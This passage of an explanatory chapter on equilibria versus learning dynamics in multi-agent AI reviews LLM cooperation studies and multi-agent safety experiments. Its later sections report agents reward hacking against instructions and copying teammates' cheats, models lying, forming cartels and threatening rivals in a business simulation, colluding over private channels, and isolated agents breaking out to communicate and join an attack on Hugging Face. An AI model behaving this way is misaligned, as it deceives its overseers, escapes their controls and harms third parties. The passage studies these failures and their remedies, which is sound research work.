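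Comparing two settings takes more runs than most people expect. Suppose that agents cooperate in all ten runs with one learning rate and in seven of ten with another. If the learning rate made no difference, all three failures would fall in the second group about one time in ten, which is too often to rule out chance. If agents cooperated in only five runs of the second group, the probability that all five failures would fall there by chance would be below 2%.

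Cooperation in every run of one setting is weaker evidence when the experimenter has tried many settings. Zhang and Zhao mapped 225 combinations of learning rates, with at least ten runs each. Suppose an experimenter ran 225 combinations ten times each in a game where agents cooperate in 70% of runs whatever the learning rates. About six combinations would show cooperation in all ten runs by chance. A combination that stands out in such a search needs to be tested with new seeds before anyone concludes that its learning rates made the difference.

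These limits apply only to the experiment's settings and training length. After 200 training episodes, Zhang and Zhao's populations had higher welfare when both types learned at equal rates (1,977) than when only the cooperators learned (1,759). In longer runs, the order was reversed over episodes 1,400 to 1,600, with welfare of 1,587 at equal rates and 1,731 when only the cooperators learned. More seeds at 200 episodes would have made the first ranking more precise but would not have shown that it would change.

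## Judging cooperation and defection in language-model agents

The learners discussed so far began training with no information about their game. Language models have already learned from vast amounts of text, including many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their developers have then trained them to be helpful. A model may therefore cooperate from the first round, before it has received any reward from the game.

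### Three sources of behaviour

Some of an agent's behaviour comes from habits it acquired in pretraining, when it learned to predict text, and in post-training, which turned it into an assistant. Multi-agent training can change these habits by updating the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, after it plays with other agents. Through in-context learning, an agent can also adapt within a conversation while its weights stay fixed, because its prompt lists the earlier rounds.

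Only the weight updates are learning dynamics in the sense used so far. A model with fixed weights is a strategy for the repeated game, like tit-for-tat, even if it adapts to its partner. That strategy may or may not be a best response, but further play will not change it.

Each source of cooperation or defection needs its own experiment. Changing the payoffs shows whether a model's first move responds to incentives. Playing the model against scripted partners shows how it adapts within a conversation, which is why *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes games against 13 fixed strategies. Comparing the model's play against the same partners before and after multi-agent training shows what the weight updates changed.

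Judging an agent by its moves alone can be misleading. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4 defected permanently after its partner defected once. A grim-trigger player behaves this way, but a model could follow the same pattern without considering the payoffs.

### Contributions that ignore the risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a game that distinguishes habit from response to incentives. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, so an equal share would be 20 per player. If the pool ends below the target, everyone loses their savings with probability p.

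A player who pays this share keeps 20 units if the target is reached. If paying nothing makes the group miss the target, the player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. Equal sharing can therefore be an equilibrium only if p is at least 0.5. Contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every risk level. When p is zero, any contribution is a pure loss.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk level, and four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. The table shows average contributions in groups of six copies of the same model. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and said that only the player's own cash payoff mattered.

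| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Gemini made the same contributions at zero risk as at 90% risk, so incentives were not the reason for its almost perfect equilibrium play at 90%. A study that tested only at 90% risk would have missed this. Strong risk aversion could explain why a model contributes 20 units at 10% risk, but not why it contributes at zero risk.

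When the risk changed, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna hardly changed their contributions under the original prompt. Yet when asked separately which of two strategies had the higher average payoff, they mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners and calculated the exact best response by trying all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves. Play was exactly optimal in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the optimum was to pay the equal share. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. For an exact best responder, risk would have explained half. These models therefore adapted to their partners within the conversation, but hardly to the level of risk.

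### Models told to maximise their own points

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found almost the opposite starting behaviour. They told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one-round games, the five newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it mostly kept its money in a public goods game.

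The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. In some versions, players met the same partner repeatedly, or changed partners but saw each new partner's record. In others, they could let a mediator choose for them, or could sign contracts that required payments for certain actions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

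| Arrangement | Average payoff, all models equally common | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| One-round game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with records of past partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that further rounds are likely enough when the mechanism depends on them. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under all four. Since each mechanism has a cooperative equilibrium, the existence of one cannot explain why contracts worked so much better than reputation.

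Cooperation in the repeated game hardly changed when the chance of another round varied between 0.7 and 0.9. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, grim trigger supports cooperation whenever that chance is at least 0.5, so theory gives no reason to expect a change, and the steady cooperation need not reflect habit. A chance of 0.3 would be a better test because cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

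The last column applies replicator dynamics to the models themselves, as if users gradually switched to better-performing products. No model learns during this process. In one-round games, this selection removed the remaining cooperators. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favoured models that cooperated with each other.

This is encouraging, but the population was limited to six models, and each combination played only three times per setting. A seventh model that exploited the survivors might change the result, just as adding or removing one strategy changed the equilibria of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma discussed earlier.

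Selection can also work against cooperation. In the collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues found that imitation within a population of six favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed less than the models it played with. In a population of 30, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write their strategies as computer programs, which made it practical to test groups of up to 256 players. When simulated users copied high earners, selfish strategies took over in larger groups and welfare was low. Players saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not single out a defector for punishment.

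### Reasoning about one round at a time

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested small open models over 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with scripted partners. Some partners were generous and helped sustain cooperation. Others were extortionate, cooperating just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player while taking most of the gains.

Two instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, cooperated about equally whether or not their partners were generous. On average, three reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous partners, though the difference ranged from 2 points for Olmo to 53 for Qwen3-8B.

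Qwen3-8B's written reasoning suggests why it often defected. It assumed that its partner would cooperate with some probability p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and chose to defect. This reasoning is correct for a single round, but it leaves out how a defection affects the partner's later moves.

Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B's difference rose from 53 to 80 points with the same weights and payoffs, so its earlier defection did not mean it was unable to reciprocate. The reminder did not help the instruction-tuned model they tried.

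### Why the cooperation rates differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the models' instructions. CoopEval told them to maximise their own points. The original prompt in the collective-risk game gave them no personal goal and included the statement that the group "must" reach its target. Neutral wording alone changed little at zero risk, but stating a personal goal cut Claude's and Gemini's contributions almost to nothing.

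The games also suggest different choices to the players. A target of 120 for six players over ten rounds suggests an equal split, while the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma has no similar compromise. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) notes that models can choose differently when the same incentives are framed differently.

The horizon also changes the equilibria, not only the wording. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) tells its agents that there is a 70% chance of another round, which is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) announced the number of rounds in a public goods game and found that agents shifted towards defection near the end. Selfish players would defect throughout, so this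 looks like partial backward induction.

The same study multiplied every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10. This leaves all the Nash equilibria unchanged, yet the models' cooperation varied with the size of the payoffs. It also varied between English and Vietnamese. In a quantal-response equilibrium, larger payoffs could change behaviour because they have the same effect as a lower temperature, but changing the language would have no effect.

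A single cooperation rate for "language models" is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the model, prompt, partners and horizon.

### What multi-agent training does to the habits

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three ten-round games. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the actions renamed A and B to make the game harder to recognise.

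In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. In Trust-and-Split, they divide coins after exchanging messages. Each agent privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 instead of 1. In both games, the pair earns most if each item goes to the agent that values it more, but each agent can gain in the current round by claiming everything.

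The agents learned independently through a policy-gradient method that compares the reward from each game with the average from similar games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's payoff started above the level for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play would have done before they too became greedy, while Llama and Gemma started badly and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

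So the cooperative habits did not protect the models from the outcome that small gradient learners reach in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a method that, like LOLA, takes the partner's learning into account, but at a cost that is practical for language models. An agent's advantage in round t, Aₜ, is how much more it earned from that round onwards than in comparable games. Let Bₜ be the partner's advantage. The method multiplies the usual policy-gradient step for round t by

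Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · Σ γ^(t−k) Aₖ

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k, γ is a discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well so far, the extra term reinforces moves that help its partner. If it has done badly, the term reinforces moves that hurt the partner.

For example, suppose β = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and the agent's only nonzero advantage so far was −1 in the previous round, when its partner defected. If the agent now makes a move that gives the partner an advantage of 2, that move's credit falls by 0.81. Over many games, this teaches the agent to reciprocate.

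The table gives average rewards per round when Qwen-2.5-7B agents played each other, with and without parts of the method.

| Training method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the extra term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Without games against earlier versions of the agent | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games that share random events | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

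Always claiming everything earns 82.5 in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, so rewards returned to roughly the greedy level at least once in each of the lower rows. The payoffs stayed the same throughout, while the learning rule, the set of training partners or the noise in the updates changed.

Agents trained with the full method cooperated conditionally. In Split No-Comm, they earned 82.0 against a partner that always claimed everything, while the partner earned 86.5. An unconditional cooperator earned 68.3 against the same partner, while the partner earned 141.7. The trained agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to their 102.7.

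Piche and colleagues trained agents with eight random seeds per game. In each of the splitting games, two of the eight runs ended with rewards typical of greedy play, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma one run was unstable. With six successes in eight runs, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is only about 40%. However, the failures may be weak evidence about incentives, because in those runs a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training degraded the updates, and the agents began to break the required answer format.

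The researchers chose β for each game as the smallest value that reliably led agents away from greed, so other settings may work less well. When they used the Qwen settings on an Olmo model, all three runs broke down.

### Whether the models could see the end coming

Backward induction could explain why the agents defected if they knew which round was last. The prompt for Split No-Comm mentions "multiple independent rounds" but not how many, so an untrained model could not work backwards from the end. A model in training could learn which round is last, because it sees the earlier rounds and every game stops after the tenth.

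Backward induction probably did not cause the defection, though. Piche and colleagues report that training with random game lengths made no difference, although they give no figures. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated in games of the same fixed length. If agents do not use the round number, both reciprocal cooperation and mutual defection can be equilibria, so the learning rule most likely led the defecting agents to the worse one.

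Two agents that cooperate to the end of a Prisoner's Dilemma of this length are in an approximate equilibrium at best, as in the earlier 100-round example. The tolerance here is 0.2 per round.

Piche and colleagues also searched for profitable deviations by training new agents against frozen models. A small Qwen model trained on Trust-and-Split learned within about 50 steps to exploit the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. New agents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate, on average over eight seeds. Such a search can miss profitable deviations.

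### Cooperation from a varied training mix

Advantage Alignment changes the learning rule and needs access to the partner's rewards during training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) kept the agents independent and changed which partners they played. Their agents were small recurrent networks, but like language models they could adapt to the history of a game while their weights stayed fixed.

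The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. They played half their games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each with random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms and with ten seeds.

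Two changes each led to mutual defection. One was to remove the fixed strategies, so that the agents trained only with each other. The other was to keep them but tell each agent at the start whether its partner was a learner and, if not, which strategy it used. To explain this, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in three steps:

1. They trained agents only against the fixed strategies. The agents learned to work out during a game what their partner was doing and to switch to a best response.
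2. They froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its own moves to steer the adaptive agent into cooperating on unequal terms.
3. They paired two extorting agents and let both keep learning. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within a game and then through the weight updates, until both mostly cooperated.

Extortion works because an unequal outcome can still leave the partner better off than mutual defection. If the extorter defects in 30% of rounds and its partner always cooperates, the extorter averages 1.3 and the partner 0.4. The partner would get 0 from mutual defection, so an agent that adapts to its own rewards can end up cooperating despite the unequal split.

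In the mixed training, all three steps happen together. The fixed strategies make it useful to adapt, adaptive agents can be extorted, and mutual extortion turns into cooperation. This also explains the effect of the labels, since an agent that knows its partner's identity doesn't need to infer it during the game. It therefore adapts less, which gives its partner less to exploit.

The evidence for the last step is weaker for one of the two algorithms, an actor-critic method. Its paired extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues also searched over the method's settings and kept the best-performing values for each experiment.

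### An equilibrium or a product of the mix

The mix of partners is part of the game the agents are trained to play, so the equilibrium and learning-dynamics explanations overlap. An agent has no reason to test a partner it knows will defect, but it does if the partner may be playing a random fixed strategy. Under that uncertainty, unconditional defection is no longer the best policy.

But the fixed strategies don't simply teach agents to cooperate, since in the long run always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7% of strategies drawn in this way. They also don't rule out mutual defection between learners. An agent could start by defecting and cooperate only with partners whose replies suggest that cooperating would earn more, and two such agents would never cooperate with each other. The mix therefore seems to influence which outcome the learners reach, as well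 as what counts as a best response.

Weis and colleagues prove that one of their algorithms has equilibria of a different kind, in which each agent's internal model predicts the agents' behaviour as well as it can. An agent at such an equilibrium might still gain by changing strategy, and the proof does not show that agents reach cooperation.

Researchers could freeze the final cooperators and train a new agent against the same mix to test for a Nash equilibrium of the training game. They could also remove the fixed strategies after cooperation has formed and continue training, to see whether the agents still need them to cooperate. If cooperation then collapsed, it would be unsafe to assume that it would survive among deployed agents that keep learning mainly from each other.

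### Which checks are affordable

The running times reported by Piche and colleagues give a sense of the costs. Each is for one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Check | How it carries over to language models | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the payoffs, goal or stated horizon | Edit the prompt | Low, no training |
| Use scripted partners or force a defection | Insert the moves into the history | Low, no training |
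| Pair agents from separate training runs | Works as before | Low once the runs exist |
| Train a new agent against a frozen one | Works even with a model behind a paid interface | 12 to 56 hours per run |
| Repeat training with new seeds | Works for open models | 6 to 48 hours per run |
| Train 100 times as long | Possible in principle | 600 to 4,800 hours per run |
| Restart with correct value estimates | No table of estimates to correct in this training method | Not available |

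The checks that reveal habits are cheap, so there is little excuse for omitting them. Exploiting a closed model is also affordable. Piche and colleagues' attack on GPT-5 nano took about 56 hours and $300 in fees, although they could afford only one seed.

Showing that at least 95% of runs cooperate takes 59 runs with different seeds, all of which must cooperate. For Trust-and-Split, these runs would take almost four months on one processor. Training a single run 100 times as long would take 200 days.

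Short training runs are especially likely to mislead when a model starts with a strong habit, such as cooperating. Suppose it defects once in 10,000 decisions and each update uses 128 games of ten rounds. It would then defect about once every eight updates, so a method that learns by comparing different moves would have almost no defections to compare with cooperation. If cooperation lasts for a few hundred updates, that may be because training has barely tested the alternative.

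Drawing new random starting weights would require repeating the pretraining, but experimenters can instead train agents to have opposite starting habits. Piche and colleagues trained strongly cooperative agents by rewarding each with the sum of both players' payoffs, and greedy ones by rewarding each with its own. Switching both groups to the same reward and continuing the training would show whether their behaviour converges or stays different, and would take only a few ordinary training runs.

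## Drawing conclusions from multi-agent safety experiments

Safety researchers put AI agents together to see whether they cheat, collude or fight, and hope to predict what similar agents will do once companies deploy them. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. The agents pursued the reward that the experimenter describes.
2. Their behaviour had settled by the time the experimenter measured it.
3. Each agent's behaviour was a best response to the others'.
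4. Deployed agents will face the same game and the same learning process.
5. Therefore the behaviour will recur.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agents pursued the reward | Choices change with the payoffs but not with the wording | Habit or imitation drives the choices |
| Behaviour had settled | Behaviour stays the same at checkpoints in much longer runs | The experimenter measured a passing phase |
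| It was a best response | A thorough search finds no profitable deviation | The agents, or the search, missed a better strategy |
| Deployment is the same | Payoffs, partners, memory and updates match | Deployed agents meet other partners or keep learning |

The conclusion can be true even if the second and third premises are false, because temporary behaviour can recur whenever someone repeats the training that produced it. If the behaviour is a game's only equilibrium, matching the payoffs may be enough to reproduce it. But the learning rule, the length of training and the contact between agents also have to match if the behaviour is a product of the learning dynamics.

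Repetition alone does not show whether agents' behaviour reflects an equilibrium or their learning dynamics. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues) reports conformity and collusion-like coordination in many repeated trials under a wide range of conditions. These behaviours were therefore not rare accidents, but both explanations predict that behaviour will recur under similar conditions.

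### Whether the agents pursued the reward

A language model in a safety test usually has fixed weights and receives no reward. The experimenter only describes a goal, so the first premise needs a direct test.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) changed the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which models learned how similar their partner was to them. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 did not qualitatively change the models' behaviour, as one would expect if they were responding to incentives. When cooperating gave the partner a larger benefit at the same cost, the Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma models cooperated even with less similar partners, while the GPT model's behaviour did not change.

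In a single round, a selfish player has no reason to react to that change, because defecting still gives it a higher payoff. The models that did react may have valued the partner's payoff, or expected a similar partner to choose as they did. Evidence that an agent responds to payoffs therefore does not show that it maximises its own payoff.

The wording of a game can also affect how much agents cooperate. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compared a business setting with one about sharing among friends, for three models and four games with fixed payoffs. Cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher in the setting about friends. This estimate comes from reconstructed published rates, not from new experiments.

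### A cheat in the shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest recent study of how misbehaviour spreads. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The paper reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Vaid preregistered every experiment, fixing its design, sample size, main outcome and predictions in advance.

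The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

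| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| First round in a team, told the same, record still empty | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

If the agents wanted acceptance, cheating was the only way to get it, whether or not a teammate had cheated. A fully informed best responder would cheat equally often in both cases. But when Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, cheating rose from 44% with none to 96% with one. The payoffs alone cannot explain this increase.

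However, an accepted cheat also shows an agent a method that works and is evidence that the automatic check will not catch it. An agent that was trying to get its work accepted but did not know how would therefore cheat more often after seeing one, even if it had no tendency to conform.

Vaid tried to separate these effects by changing only the label on the same cheat. When the label said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Approval or the expected consequences therefore mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. They could run the visible tests themselves, so they learned how to pass even from a rejected cheat.

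The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. If these cases were independent, the method used earlier for training runs would put its cheating rate below about 3.5% with 95% confidence. But the cases involved repeated attempts at the same problems, so the uncertainty is larger.

### Whether the cheating had settled

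In another experiment, Vaid placed agents in networks of 256. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the rest rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

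Cheating was still rising when the experiment ended, so the 30% figure doesn't show whether it would have kept rising, levelled off or faded. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second programming problem, so the spread also depended on the task. The agents in a network influence one another, so they are not independent observations.

The agents' weights were fixed, and only the code they could read changed. So a group can have its own dynamics even when none of its members is training.

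These changes mostly lasted only as long as the conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. A deployed system that keeps long conversations could therefore behave very differently from one that starts a new conversation for each task.

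### When copying grows and when it dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models by reinforcement learning with a grader that could be tricked, and the models learned to trick it. They then gave other agents the models' passing code as examples, and gave those agents' code to further agents in a chain.

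Let x be the share of cheats among the passing submissions, and suppose it is small. An agent that reads k examples sees exactly one cheat with a probability of about kx. If it sees one, it copies the method with probability θ. Without cheating, it produces passing code with probability u. The share of cheats among the next passing submissions is therefore about kθx/u, which means that each step multiplies x by

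R = kθ/u

Cheating grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. For example, if agents read five examples, copy a cheat 10% of the time and pass honestly 40% of the time, R is 1.25. A 2% share of cheats then grows to about 6% in five steps. If the agents pass honestly 80% of the time, R is 0.625 and the share falls to about 0.2%. So the same agents may spread a cheat on hard tasks and eliminate it on easy ones. This fits the experiments, in which honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but cheating persisted in several chains on hard tasks and grew in some.

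The formula assumes that agents cheat only after seeing an example, but Vaid's agents sometimes cheated without one. If cheating of this kind adds a share c at each step, then when R is below 1, total cheating levels off near c/(1 − R) instead of disappearing. With c at 2% and R at 0.625, that is about 5%.

The two studies rank models differently. In one of the tests by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied a cheat in 74% of cases after reading five examples, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.2%. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied often and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The model versions and the cheats differed, so neither ranking necessarily holds for the companies' models in general.

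A low rate of cheating may apply only to the first attempt. When GPT-5.5 failed at first and could try again with feedback, it adopted the same cheat in roughly 15% to 25% of those cases.

### Agents that report a cheat

Agents may report a teammate's cheat rather than copy it. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026), Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a group of 100 research agents. Some reported a cheat to the group but, as Vaid notes, lacked the tools to stop it from spreading. Counting only cheaters would miss these agents, and rewarding them for reporting would achieve little if nothing was then done about the cheat.

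A warning may also be less effective if it comes after a cheat is recorded as accepted. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate's warning when the cheat had no label, but 82% did so after the same warning when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

### Plans that agents do not carry out

Agents' messages to each other can be a poor guide to their actions. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on cooperative tasks such as scheduling meetings and allocating software work. The researchers gave two agents in each team a private channel and measured possible collusion in two ways. They had another language model rate the messages from 0 to 5, and they calculated how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice, which is the quantity that exploitability averages. The pair had an advantage if its members could have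 gained less from such a change than their teammates.

| Instructions to the pair | Models whose advantage rose with the private channel | Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperative instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row is weak evidence of collusion. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage rose or fell by chance, at least 11 of the 19 advantages would rise about one time in three, and at least 15 would rise about one time in a hundred. Nakamura and colleagues also caution that they could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more room to communicate.

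In one study, agents often planned to collude in their messages but then chose actions that were not collusive, a pattern called "collusion on paper". Possible reasons include poor coordination and a lack of useful collusive actions. A researcher who read only the messages would overestimate the damage, but measuring only the actions would miss an attempt that might succeed in another setting.

Each agent acted only once after the discussion. Nakamura and colleagues chose this design partly to keep learning dynamics and delayed effects out of the measurements. But the results therefore cannot show whether agents would learn to carry out their plans if they kept practising together.

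### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 seemed to want information about the program that scored their tasks, 25 were following assignments or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

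Either incentives or imitation could explain this evidence. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, which gave them a reason to cheat, but they could also see others cheating. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The participants were therefore not a random sample, and may have been more easily influenced by their peers than other agents would have been.

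Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. That is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score, though some of them thought they had little left to lose.

A controlled experiment would give the same model solvable and impossible tasks, each with and without contact between agents. If the model cheated similarly on impossible tasks with or without contact, incentives would be the better explanation. If contact increased cheating even on solvable tasks, imitation or deference to other agents would be the better explanation. The investigators could not query the main model and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes one cause was training agents to work under the direction of others.

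### False alarms and false comfort

Researchers raise a false alarm when they mistake a passing phase of training for an incentive problem. Perolat and colleagues' agents exhausted the apples at one stage of training, but the apples later recovered under the same rules. If the researchers had stopped training before the recovery, they might have redesigned the rewards unnecessarily. The redesign also might not have stopped the agents from removing one another in the later phase.

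Researchers who mistake temporary cooperation for a stable property may wrongly conclude that a system is safe. The two Q-learners in the opening example cooperated for about two million rounds. If deployed copies played 1,000 rounds a day and kept learning, cooperation would last about five and a half years. At a million rounds a day, it would end after about two days. The period of use that a test covers therefore depends on how often the deployed agents interact.

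Wrongly concluding that a group is safe is usually the more dangerous error, because people discover it after deployment. But a false alarm can lead a developer to abandon a safe design or spend months changing incentives when the fault lies in the training. It therefore makes sense to demand stronger evidence before declaring a group safe than before investigating it further.

### Choosing a remedy

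If harmful behaviour is an equilibrium, the remedy is to change the payoffs or the rules, whereas behaviour produced by the learning dynamics calls for changing how agents train or what they learn from each other. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so changing only how the agents train leaves the incentive to defect in place.

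Suppose two agents defect because defecting has a higher payoff. Retraining them to cooperate 9,999 times in 10,000 doesn't change the payoffs. If they then keep learning by adjusting their log-odds, their probability of cooperating falls to one half after about 5,000 units of time, as calculated earlier.

Now suppose the designer imposes a fine of 3 on each defection, so that cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. The equation is the same as before with cooperation and defection exchanged, so if both agents start out cooperating only once in 10,000 rounds, they need about 5,000 units of time to reach 50% cooperation. Defection could easily outlast the experiment despite the fine, so the designer also has to change the training, for instance by making the agents explore more.

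Real systems often need both kinds of remedy. A better grader changes the payoffs by not rewarding cheats, and if it also keeps those cheats out of the shared record, it changes what agents can copy. Suppose a reviewer lets through 20% of cheats and 80% of honest solutions. The ratio of cheats to honest solutions then falls to a quarter of what it was, and R in the earlier example falls from 1.25 to about 0.31. Hu and colleagues found that reviewers blocked most cheats, but even the strictest ones rejected some genuine solutions.

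Rejecting a cheat but leaving it visible appears to be less effective, judging by the 34% in Vaid's reviewer experiment. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Other changes in contact did reduce cheating. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In a team whose record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

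There is also some evidence that changing the training can help. In Vending Bench Arena, where models run competing simulated businesses, Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to make the models resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that the training was a cause, though Opus 4.8 may differ from earlier models in other ways too.

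Harmful behaviour that arises from a group's dynamics can persist after its original cause stops. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) develops a theory in which conformity can trap individually well-behaved agents in harmful collective states for a long time. Beyond a tipping point, a few hostile agents can shift the group irreversibly, even if they later stop manipulating it. The designer may therefore have to reset the agents or their shared memory as well as remove the cause.

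### Harm during a passing phase

One might object that the distinction between equilibria and learning dynamics matters little to the people affected. If agents break into a company's systems, the company suffers the damage whether the agents were in equilibrium or would have stopped a week later. Temporary behaviour can even be worse than a lasting pattern if it causes irreversible harm.

That is a good reason to measure harm throughout a run instead of only at the end, and to stop dangerous behaviour before anyone knows its cause, because cutting off the agents' access works whatever the cause.

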